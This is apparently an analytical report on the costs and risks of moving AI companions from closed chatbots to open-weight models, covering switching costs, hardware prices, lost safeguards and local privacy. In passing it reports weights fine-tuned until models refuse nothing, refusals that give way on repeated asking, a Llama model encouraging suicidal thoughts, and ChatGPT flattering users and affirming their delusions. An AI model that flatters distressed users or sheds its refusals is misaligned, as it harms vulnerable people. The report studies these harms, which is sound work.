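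Fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI would have given users a better starting point than Gemma, because its voice was already close to the right one. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. Any fine-tuned GPT-4o will stop working on the day OpenAI shuts down the version it was trained from. OpenAI says it can sometimes provide dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running, but developers have to arrange this with its sales team, which probably rules it out for someone who wants to keep one companion.

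## What does leaving cost, and when is it worth it?

Someone who leaves a closed chatbot for an open-weight model on a company's servers can expect to pay a few dollars a month and spend some time moving their companion. Running a good model at home can cost over $5,000 up front. For people who would suffer badly if their companion's personality changed again, switching to a hosted model can be worth the trouble, but running one at home rarely is unless they already own the hardware.

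### Why people put up with a worse product

Buyers face a switching cost when they have invested in one seller and would have to make the same investment again with another (Klemperer, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, 2005). Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) lists learning costs, transaction costs and "artificial" costs that firms impose, such as discounts for repeat purchases. A person who moves an AI companion to a home computer has to learn new software, buy hardware and transfer files, and may lose the rest of an annual subscription.

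Switching costs can also be psychological. According to Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), people come to prefer products they have already chosen. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that an AI's memory strengthens this effect, because a user who leaves has to start again with a system that knows nothing about them. This argument is theoretical. Switching costs can be large even for products without memory. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study in which households behaved as if changing breakfast cereals cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand, though some may simply have liked their usual cereal.

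In the simplest model of such a market, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs $20 per period and switching firms costs the customer $5. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under $25, because its rival can't profitably charge less than $20 and the customer would lose $5 by switching. Both firms foresee this, so they cut their first-period price to $15 to win the customer. The customer pays $40 in total, the same as without switching costs, but pays less in the first period and more in the second.

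Farrell and Klemperer point out that a firm can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that contracts rarely cover future quality. A chatbot subscription has a stated monthly price but usually no promise about the model's tone. Switching costs keep some unhappy users from leaving even if the provider changed the model for safety reasons and didn't intend to exploit anyone.

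A firm that takes full advantage of its current customers may lose future ones. Economists write the trade-off as

value of the firm = profit now + *δ* × value next period

where *δ* is what a dollar next period is worth today, and the value next period depends on how many customers the firm has kept or won. In a fast-growing market, new customers matter more, so the firm has a stronger reason to keep its offer attractive. But AI providers usually offer the same models to old and new users, and a change that attracts many newcomers can pay off even if it drives away a few people who loved the old model.

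Reputation limits this, because newcomers may hesitate to build a companion on a service known for taking companions away. Farrell and Klemperer write that a firm can reassure customers by building a reputation for treating them as if they were free to leave, or by licensing a second supplier so that they can leave. Open weights have much the same effect as a second supplier, since any host can offer the same model.

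### A rule for deciding

A user who is thinking of leaving can compare the monthly benefit with the one-off cost. Leaving pays when

*T*[(*w* − *k*) − (*v* − *p* − *qD*)] > *S*

The symbols mean:

- *T*: the number of months the user expects to go on using a chatbot
- *v* and *p*: the monthly value of the closed service to the user, and its monthly price
- *q*: the chance each month of a harmful change to the closed service
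- *D*: the cost to the user of one such change, including distress
- *w* and *k*: the monthly value of the open-weight model, and its monthly running cost
- *S*: the one-off cost of moving, including the user's time

The values *v*, *w* and *D* are the amounts the user would be willing to pay, and nobody has measured them for people with AI companions. Dividing *S* by *T* gives the monthly shortfall a user will tolerate before leaving. If moving costs $360 and the user looks 36 months ahead, they will stay with a service that is worth up to $10 a month less to them than the alternative.

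The rule doesn't discount future amounts, so a dollar in three years counts as much as a dollar today. This slightly favours leaving, because the costs come first and the benefits later. Only future losses count, since someone who has just lost GPT-4o can't recover it by leaving. That loss is a reason to leave only if the replacement is worse or the user expects more changes.

### What an open-weight model costs to run

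The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top graphics card for home computers, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed version of the 31-billion-parameter model that Luca's user chose. In September 2026 it cost about $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200, about two and a half times the list price. Prices were still rising that autumn, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had gone up by 35% in three months. A card with 24 gigabytes could run the same compressed model for well under $5,090.

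People can avoid buying hardware by running a smaller model on a laptop or phone, which can handle a few billion parameters, according to *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests, a model with 4 billion parameters got 78.8% of medical exam questions right when it answered directly, taking 9.8 seconds a question, and 86.2% when it reasoned first, taking 81 seconds. Those times are for a data-centre graphics card, so a phone would probably take longer.

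Electricity adds little to the cost. A computer that draws 700 watts for two hours a day uses 42 kilowatt-hours a month, or about $8 at an assumed 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Hosted models need no special hardware. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* (2026), a catalogue that takes its figures from OpenRouter, lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at $0.10 per million input tokens and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at $0.14. At these prices, the hypothetical companion user who goes through 500,000 tokens a day would pay about $2 a month for input. Output costs more per token, but most of this user's tokens are input. Stronger open-weight models cost more, and those closest to the leading closed models are listed at roughly 30% to 60% of their rivals' prices, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

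With hosting this cheap, a home computer takes a very long time to pay for itself. One member of r/LocalLLaMA, quoted by Lee, Howison and colleagues, compared a computer with Apple's M4 chip to OpenAI's models and estimated that the computer would need "6 years of running... at its absolute limit" to cover its cost. For someone who chats two hours a day, that would be 72 years. The member who saved $380 by processing 8 billion tokens at home did much better, but the companion user would need about 44 years to process that many. Both estimates date from January 2025 or earlier, so the prices behind them are out of date.

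### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first publicly available closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights became public in November.

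Other measures give a similar or larger gap. The research group Epoch AI's index puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be closer to what users experience. The gap also varies by subject. Barry puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

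These comparisons matter less to someone who misses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that by December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. Open-weight models therefore had roughly GPT-4o's abilities, though not its personality, more than a year before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT.

The leading open-weight models are also far too big for a home computer. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up about 550 gigabytes, which would require 18 RTX 5090 cards at a total cost of about $92,000. Raschka's figures therefore apply to hosted use. Most people who self-host will run a smaller model, so the gap will be wider for them.

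### Three users

The following examples use the prices above and invented values for everything else. Each user looks 36 months ahead. GPT-4o's users went through a removal, safety routing and a final retirement in about six months, but such changes had been less frequent before, so the examples assume that app users face a 10% chance of a harmful change each month. The developer can use a fixed version, so the monthly chance is one in twelve.

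| Staying with the closed service | Casual user | Companion user | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly value (*v*) | $10 | $100 | $3,000 |
| Monthly price (*p*) | $0 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Cost of one harmful change (*D*) | $2 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Net monthly value (*v* − *p* − *qD*) | $9.80 | $30 | $1,875 |

The next table compares this with leaving. The cost of moving includes the user's time, valued at $20 an hour for the casual and companion users and $75 an hour for the developer.

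| Move | Value (*w*) | Running cost (*k*) | Gain over 36 months | Cost of moving (*S*) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, hosted | $9 | $1 | −$65 | $20 | No |
| Casual user, small model on own laptop | $6 | $0 | −$137 | $100 | No |
| Companion user, hosted | $80 | $5 | $1,620 | $400 | Yes |
| Companion user, at home with a new card | $80 | $8 | $1,512 | $5,890 | No |
| Companion user, at home with a card they own | $80 | $8 | $1,512 | $800 | Yes |
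| Developer, hosted | $3,000 | $600 | $18,900 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Developer, at home with a new card | $3,000 | $465 | $23,760 | $11,090 | Yes |

**The casual user** stays because the closed service is free and better. Even if switching took no time, it would leave this user worse off. A harmful change would have to cost them more than about $26, instead of $2, before switching to a hosted open-weight model became worthwhile.

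**The companion user's** decision depends mostly on *D*, the cost of a harmful change, and on whether they already own a suitable graphics card. With the other figures unchanged, hosted use is worth it if *D* is above about $161. Self-hosting is worth it above $302 with a card they already own, and above $1,716 with a new one. A few people may well value a companion that highly, such as the forum member who applied for 13-hour shifts to get one back.

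A new card would keep some resale value. If the user could sell it for half its purchase price after three years, the cost of moving would fall to $3,345, still more than twice the gain. Renting a machine avoids the purchase but raises the running cost. At two hours a day, renting would be worth it only if it cost less than about 46 cents an hour.

The companion user's result also depends on how convincing the copy is. The example assumes the copy is worth $80 a month, compared with $100 for the original. If it were worth less than about $46, even hosted use wouldn't be worthwhile. For someone like Rui's user, who believes that the companion can't exist without GPT-4o, the copy might be worth nothing. A user who dislikes a host reading intimate messages would also value hosted use less. Counting the risk of having to change hosts as a cost of $2 a month would reduce the three-year gain by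 only $72.

**The developer** gains mainly from the lower price. The example assumes that the open-weight model does the task equally well at 60% of the closed model's price. Hosted use gains the developer $525 a month, with $400 from the lower bill and $125 from avoiding broken workflows. If the closed model's bill were only $100 a month, the price saving would fall to $40, and most of the gain would come from avoiding broken workflows. Hosted use would still bring a net gain, but self-hosting would lose money because the developer would spend five hours a month on maintenance.

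Whether the open-weight model does the work equally well depends on the task. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain ground in repetitive automation, while closed models may dominate some other areas. If the open-weight model's output were worth about 15% less, the developer would have no reason to move to a host.

Moving long documents or conversations to a new host costs little, even though the user loses the discount that hosts give for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared a service that had a history in its cache with a new service reading it for the first time. At 200,000 tokens, the new service charged about 26 times as much, but 44% less than the old service would have charged without its cache. At $0.14 per million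 tokens, reading 200,000 tokens for the first time costs less than three cents.

Few developers leave in practice. Kim found that only 8% switched providers when a model was retired. One reason may be that closed models keep improving, which the rule leaves out. If new closed models raised the monthly value of the developer's work by $30 each month, the extra value would add up to $18,900 over three years and cancel the whole gain from hosted use. The developer could also upgrade the open-weight model, but would then have to test the workflow again. Someone who wants a companion to stay the same has less to gain from improvements.

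### Why another closed service is usually cheaper

Moving a companion to a rival chatbot takes much of the same work as moving it to an open-weight model. Either way, the user has to export old conversations, write a description of the companion and test the result. Self-hosting adds the cost of the hardware and of the time spent learning the software, which together come to $5,490 in the example with a new card. Spread over 36 months, this is about $153 a month, more than seven $20 subscriptions. A subscriber can also try the rival for a month and cancel, while someone who has bought a card has to sell it to recover any of the money.

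Awan and colleagues infer from the large number of people who use several chatbots that switching costs are low. This is convincing evidence that opening another account is easy, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to move a companion with a year of shared history.

Moving to a rival closed service leaves the risk of another harmful change, so *qD* stays in the calculation. Moving to a hosted open-weight model removes most of that risk, and the switching cost is about the same. On these figures, strongly attached users should often prefer the open-weight model, yet most of those whom researchers have traced chose Claude, Grok or another closed chatbot. They may have expected a better copy there, or wanted features such as voice.

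Others may never have considered a hosted open-weight model. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish switching costs from search costs, meaning what it takes to find out what the alternatives are, and note that much of the evidence can't separate the two. A popular migration guide that recommends Claude lowers the search cost only for Claude.

### What could make leaving cheaper

Easier software would make self-hosting take less time. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about complicated installation and scattered instructions, and one asked why running a model was any harder than running Firefox. They praised PocketPal, an app that runs models on a phone, for making local AI more accessible. Lee, Howison and colleagues collected these posts before February 2025, so the software may have become easier to use since.

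Exportable memory would help people move to any service. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) reports that exporting data from large platforms takes several steps and produces files in different formats with no guidance on using them, and it expects that most users won't bother. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that shared technical standards make it easier to connect the same tools to different models, but memory that stays with the provider makes leaving harder. Switching can therefore become harder even while models become cheaper to use.

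AI agents could do much of the remaining work. An agent with access to the user's computer could convert the exported chats, draft the companion's description and install the software. The closed chatbot itself could also help the user set up its replacement. No study has measured how much time this saves people with AI companions. Agents would also make it easier to move to a rival closed service, so they wouldn't necessarily increase the share of departing users who choose open weights.

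With the companion user's figures, self-hosting would pay only if a new graphics card cost less than about $700, or about $1,500 if setup took no time. Card prices have been rising. Better small models are more likely to make self-hosting cheap, because people could run a good companion on a computer they already own. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* notes that some models that needed a data centre a year earlier already run on consumer devices. A user who exports their conversations now could wait for a suitable model, even if the closed service changes in the meantime.

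## Which protections are lost when use leaves the provider, and how much does that matter?

People who run a companion on their own computer lose every protection that depends on a company seeing the conversation, such as misuse monitoring, age checks and crisis routing. They keep the protections the developer trained into the weights, although further training can weaken them. People who use an open-weight model through a host lose less, depending on the host. The loss probably makes little practical difference to most users, but it could matter a great deal to the few who reach a crisis. The harm to them depends on how the open-weight model responds compared with the service they would otherwise have used.

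### Where each safeguard works

| Safeguard | On a host's servers | On the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | If the host keeps and checks messages | No |
| Account bans | Yes, but other hosts stay open | No |
| Filters on messages and replies | If the host or app adds them | Only if the user installs them |
| Crisis routing | If the app offers it | Only if the user sets it up |
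| Age checks | If the host or app makes them | No |
| Incident reporting | For whatever the host notices | Only if the user reports it |
| Correcting or withdrawing a faulty model | The host can replace its own copy | Only the user can |
| Trained refusals | Yes, unless someone has weakened them | Yes, unless someone has weakened them |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Yes | Yes, unless someone trains it back in |

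The middle column shows what a host could do, and many may do less, as the small companion sites with weak age checks do.

Misuse monitoring means searching conversations for signs of harmful use, with software and sometimes human reviewers, and it can lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation. The campaign promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel, using copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts. A company hosting an open-weight model could have done the same only if it had kept enough of the messages to investigate, and the operators could then have switched to another host. If they had run the model on their own machine, there would have been no account to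 ban.

Human reviewers may see a dangerous conversation too late. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the few people assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI also refers some cases to the police, and made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company published no baseline for comparison, but if ChatGPT has 800 million users, that is about one referral per 4 million people each quarter. At that rate, the 31,000 people who, by the high estimate, moved to local models would have produced about one referral every 32 years. The people who leave may not be typical, but they would have to be very unusual for the loss of police referrals to matter much.

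Filters are separate programs that check a message before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user. A person who self-hosts a model can install a filter or switch it off. Refusals on commercial services can be easy to get around too. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 people with AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, and one said that a service might refuse a request four times and accept it on the fifth.

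Age checks let a provider give children a stricter version of the product. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI planned to stop giving under-18s practical information about weapons. The existing protections for teenagers were unreliable. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that the guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a failure in the suicide alerts, the feature parents might most want to rely on. A teenager who downloads an open-weight model faces no age check, but needs a suitable computer and some technical skill.

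Incident reporting depends on someone noticing a problem and having somewhere to report it. A provider can spot the same failure across thousands of conversations, while a person who self-hosts sees only their own conversations. Providers can also share their tools. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool that detects child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for developers (announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). A host could run such a tool on the messages that pass through its servers, but someone who makes this material at home is unlikely to install it.

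A provider that hosts a model can correct it for all its users, and the improvement can be large. In October 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about delusions, mania and similar problems. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the August version responded as the company wanted 27% of the time and the updated version 92%. ChatGPT's users got the improvement without doing anything. If the August version had been an open-weight model, everyone who had downloaded it would have kept it until they chose to replace it.

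Correction is also the one safeguard that directly conflicts with a stable personality. A user can add a filter to a local companion without changing its character, but a company can't repair a model it has no way to alter. Lee, Howison and colleagues note that critics of open models say these models lack an "undo button".

### What stays in the weights

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for turning down certain requests. This changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so further training can make it answer again without teaching it the dangerous subject. Research cited by Lee, Howison and colleagues found that people with access to the weights could modify models until they no longer refused any request.

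Fine-tuning a companion may unintentionally weaken its refusals. The user who rebuilt Luca trained Gemma on thousands of GPT-4o's replies, including any flattery or poor advice they contained. A model that faithfully copies GPT-4o's warmth could also copy how it responded to people in distress.

Trained refusals can fail even when nobody has tampered with them. US government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on offensive hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which use software flaws to attack systems.

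A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because anyone who wants to restore the missing skill has to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more data, computing power and expertise. But the model can still use such material if a user puts it in the prompt, and it may infer some of it from general knowledge.

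Moonshot used this method on Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

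| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reduced its lead over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs, so a developer can't remove all of that skill and still sell a good coding model. The comparison does not test how easily someone could train the removed ability back in.

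Filtering training data is also a poor way to protect people who use AI companions. A companion can do without material on attacking networks, but a model that had read nothing about suicide would be bad at recognising a suicidal user. The harm in these conversations often comes from flattery or from agreeing with a delusion, which require no specialised knowledge.

### How many users are in crisis, and does routing help them?

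OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the updated GPT-5's replies with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% |
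| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The shares are small, but 0.15% of 800 million weekly users would be 1.2 million people. If the several hundred to 31,000 people who may have moved to local models showed suicidal signs at the same rate, that would be between one and 47 people in a given week. People with AI companions may well be at higher risk. At ten times the rate, the range would be eight to 465. The total over a year would be higher, since different people reach a crisis in different weeks.

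Because these conversations are so rare, any system that looks for them will also catch many people who are not in crisis. The share of flagged users who really are in crisis is

correct flags = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of users in crisis, *r* is the share of them the system detects, and *f* is the share of other users it flags by mistake. Take *p* as 0.15% and suppose, as an invented example, that the system detects 90% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people in crisis and 9,985 who were not. Only 12% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms in order to detect a useful share of the real cases.

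This helps explain why safety routing annoyed so many people. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues, who had filed a disability complaint against OpenAI, described the change in tone after being rerouted: "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." Another said that filters had interrupted harmless conversations about women's sexual health. A third preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which warn users without changing the conversation. The 20 participants came from forums about AI companions, so they are likely to care more about such interruptions than most people do.

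The main evidence that routing helps is that newer models give better replies. When OpenAI announced safety routing in September 2025, it said that reasoning models applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The clinicians' ratings suggest that a suicidal user of GPT-4o would be about half as likely to get an undesired answer if the updated GPT-5 replied instead.

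That comparison is indirect because the clinicians rated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model, while the September announcement was about reasoning models. The conversations were chosen for their difficulty, and any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings also may not predict what happened to the people who received the replies. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies fell by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it had introduced a better model and other safeguards together, so the contribution of routing is unknown.

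A full assessment of routing would also count the people who leave because of it. Most of the people in Duchesne and Xu's survey who had left ChatGPT gave routing as their main reason. Suppose routing cuts undesired replies by 52% for users in crisis who stay, while those who leave switch to a model that gives twice as many undesired replies as GPT-4o did. Routing would still reduce the total number of undesired replies unless more than about 34% of users in crisis left. The share who leave is probably far lower, so routing can do good overall while making things worse for some of the people it was meant to protect.

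There is much less evidence about how open-weight models handle a crisis. OpenAI compared only its own models. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, a Llama model encouraged suicidal thoughts, so a widely used open-weight model can fail badly, but the simulation didn't measure how often this happens. Anyone could test this more thoroughly, because the weights are public. Clinicians could rate replies from Gemma or DeepSeek to the same conversations they used for a closed model. The test should include versions that users have fine-tuned into companions, since those are what a distressed person would be talking to.

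Some harm develops too slowly for crisis routing to catch. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into talking about their feelings. One could not remember how it had begun and noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Participants described becoming dependent on the chatbots, which confirmed only their side of a dispute. Vecchione and colleagues argue that safeguards built for moments of acute danger largely miss these slower harms.

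OpenAI has addressed part of that criticism by adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and training its models to encourage relationships with other people. Someone who gradually becomes dependent on a local companion wouldn't benefit from that training. They would lose little without crisis routing, because they might never write a message that triggered it.

### How much harm does leaving add?

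The harm done by an open-weight companion can't all be blamed on the move. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, meaning the added harm compared with what would have happened otherwise:

marginal harm = harm with the open-weight model − harm with the service the person would have used instead

The number of undesired replies is a rough measure of how much the lost protections matter to someone in crisis. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4o gave 40 undesired replies in every 100 difficult conversations about suicide, and that routing moved 80% of these conversations to the updated GPT-5. At 52% fewer, GPT-5 would give about 19 per 100, so the average for GPT-4o's users would be about 23. Compared with that routed service, an open-weight model that gave 40 would add 17 undesired replies per 100 conversations, while one that gave 20 would give three fewer. An open-weight model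 would therefore have to be a good deal safer than GPT-4o to match a service with working crisis routing.

GPT-4o has been unavailable in the ChatGPT app since February 2026. People who stay there always get a newer model, so the comparison figure in this example is 19 or lower. That makes leaving look riskier than it was in 2025. But someone who would otherwise have moved to a small companion app may lose less protection. Eom and colleagues interviewed two people who had bad experiences on services whose owners could have intervened. One deleted a companion on Nomi.AI because it kept bringing up a sexual fetish despite repeated attempts to stop it. The other had lasting nightmares after companions introduced sexual violence without warning.

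Some of the worst reported cases also happened on ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Her mental health was getting worse in the autumn of 2024, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's usual model and OpenAI had not yet introduced safety routing. A lawsuit covered in Landymore's *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a young mother to kill herself. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, other users describe delusions that grew as ChatGPT affirmed them. Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation into user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

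The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and none of these accounts can show how often such harm occurs. They do show that a provider may be able to intervene and still fail to do so in time. OpenAI could have held back the sycophantic update of April 2025, but its review found that sycophancy "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern", as quoted by Vecchione and colleagues. The company built many of its protections for distressed users only after people had come to harm.

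These cases don't show that local models are safer. ChatGPT has far more users, so it would produce more tragedies even if its rate of harm were much lower. Deaths linked to a local companion would also be harder to find. No company would hold the conversations, and relatives might have nobody to sue and so no reason to make the case public.

Changes imposed by a provider also cause distress, which users can avoid by running a frozen model. Do and colleagues found that suicidal language on forums rose after such disruptions. A person who is stable with their current companion but would be devastated to lose it might be safer running the model themselves, while someone with a history of delusions might be safer with a provider that can correct a model that encourages them. The average effect of leaving could therefore be small even if leaving makes some people much safer and others much less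 safe.

### People who want to cause harm

People who want to run scams or break into computers care very little about a stable personality. They already have strong reasons to leave a closed service, which may refuse their requests, monitor them or ban them, and they would have those reasons even if providers never changed a model's tone. Demand for stable personalities therefore directly pushes almost no deliberate misusers to open-weight models.

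Closed services do offer criminals better models. NIST, the American government's standards agency, says Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a different hacking test from Moonshot's, and that this was the highest result for an open-weight model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks on the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. However, the evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models. Members of the public can't do that, so a criminal has to choose between a stronger model with those safeguards and a weaker one without them.

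That choice is becoming easier as open-weight models improve. K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as Kimi K3 did, even though the company had removed the hacking data. The extra risk comes from the models' abilities, which developers improve mainly to attract programmers and businesses.

Moonshot's policy is an example of reasoning about marginal risk. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own measurements, K3.1 Pro was worse at hacking than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already available, but the version without the cuts would have been better than V4.1-Flash. The added risk looks small if we compare K3.1 Pro only with what people could already download. But if every developer makes this comparison, the ability available to everyone can keep rising, even though each new model is only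 slightly more dangerous than the last or slightly less dangerous than a rival's. The estimated added risk is much larger if we compare K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3, or with a world in which no company released such weights.

Demand for companions could still indirectly help people who misuse models. More customers make it worthwhile to run hosting services, simplify installation and compress models for home computers, and criminals can benefit from all of this work. But people who left a closed service to keep a personality are probably a very small part of that market. Tunguz credits developers with the recent growth in open-weight use. The same tools would almost certainly exist even if every former GPT-4o user had stayed with OpenAI.

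The indirect effect may be larger for tools that companion users particularly want. A scammer who fakes a romance for months needs a character that remembers earlier conversations and never slips into an assistant's voice, and people try to give a rebuilt companion the same qualities. Someone who removes a model's refusals so that it will write erotic scenes may also share a version that answers far more dangerous requests. Both effects are plausible, but their size is unknown. People who want roleplay for other reasons create the same demand, and there seem to be many more of them.

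### What local use keeps private, and where it leaks

The monitoring that protects some users also exposes everyone's conversations to the company. The Pulitzer Center describes a reviewer of ChatGPT messages who felt "like she read people's diaries for a living". People with AI companions have particular reason to worry about exposure, since one of the 20 participants Eom and colleagues interviewed had received death threats after posting a screenshot of a chat. Two of the 20 ran local models because of privacy concerns, so for them losing the provider's monitoring was a benefit of leaving.

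Running a model at home keeps the conversation away from an AI company, but other people or programs may still be able to read it. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They put a unique random code in each prompt, then looked for the code in the computer's memory and files. They also watched for outgoing connections while two popular programs, LM Studio and Ollama, ran the models.

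Neither program sent prompts to an outside server during the tests, including 205 sessions with Ollama. The researchers also made more than 12 million attempts to crash the software or bypass its checks with damaged model files, and none succeeded. These results are good evidence that a local conversation stays on the machine, at least with the versions and settings they tested.

The prompts stayed in the computer's memory after the model replied. Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies, because the software copies the text several times while preparing it and doesn't erase the old copies. When 12 users took turns on the same running program, the researchers could recover text from 11 of them. Code that wiped some of the copies reduced the recovered text by 69%, but the same number of users remained exposed. Moving part of the work to a graphics card did not solve the problem either. After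 the researchers shut the program down, they found no copies in the areas they had been searching.

To read this memory, an attacker would need a program running under the same user account, such as a malicious browser extension. A file on the disk is easier to find. By default, LM Studio wrote prompts to an ordinary text log, where the researchers could still read them days later. Turning off the "logSensitiveData" setting and restarting the program stopped this. The researchers found no such copies in the files they checked for Ollama. Someone hiding a companion from a partner who shares the computer would therefore gain more protection from changing this setting than from choosing a different model.

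Sharing a local model with other people creates further risks. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. When the option to save conversations was on, one person with a valid access key could load a conversation saved by another. This worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other person's secret. The flaw poses little risk to someone who is the only user of their companion, but a hobbyist who runs companions for friends, or a small site that runs them for customers, could expose users' conversations to one another.

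Some owners also leave their models open to the internet, perhaps to use them from a phone. On July 4, 2026, the researchers counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone online could reach. Many of these may belong to companies or researchers, and a reachable server does not necessarily reveal old chats. But a user who puts an unprotected home server online can end up with less privacy than a commercial service would have given them.

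Companion users also deliberately keep a permanent record, which creates a privacy risk the experiment did not cover. The exported conversations, the searchable memory and the description of the relationship may all sit in readable files on one computer. Encrypting the disk protects these files if a thief takes the computer while it is switched off, but not if someone else uses it after the owner has logged in.

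## What can providers do to keep these users?

To keep a personality exactly as it was, a provider must keep running the old model or release its weights. Longer notice, personality settings and exported memories can't do this, but they may make a change less distressing. No study has shown that they keep users from leaving.

| Measure | What the user keeps | Cost to the provider | Safety price |
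|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | The old model, for a few more weeks or months | Running two models for longer | Users meet the old model's flaws for longer |
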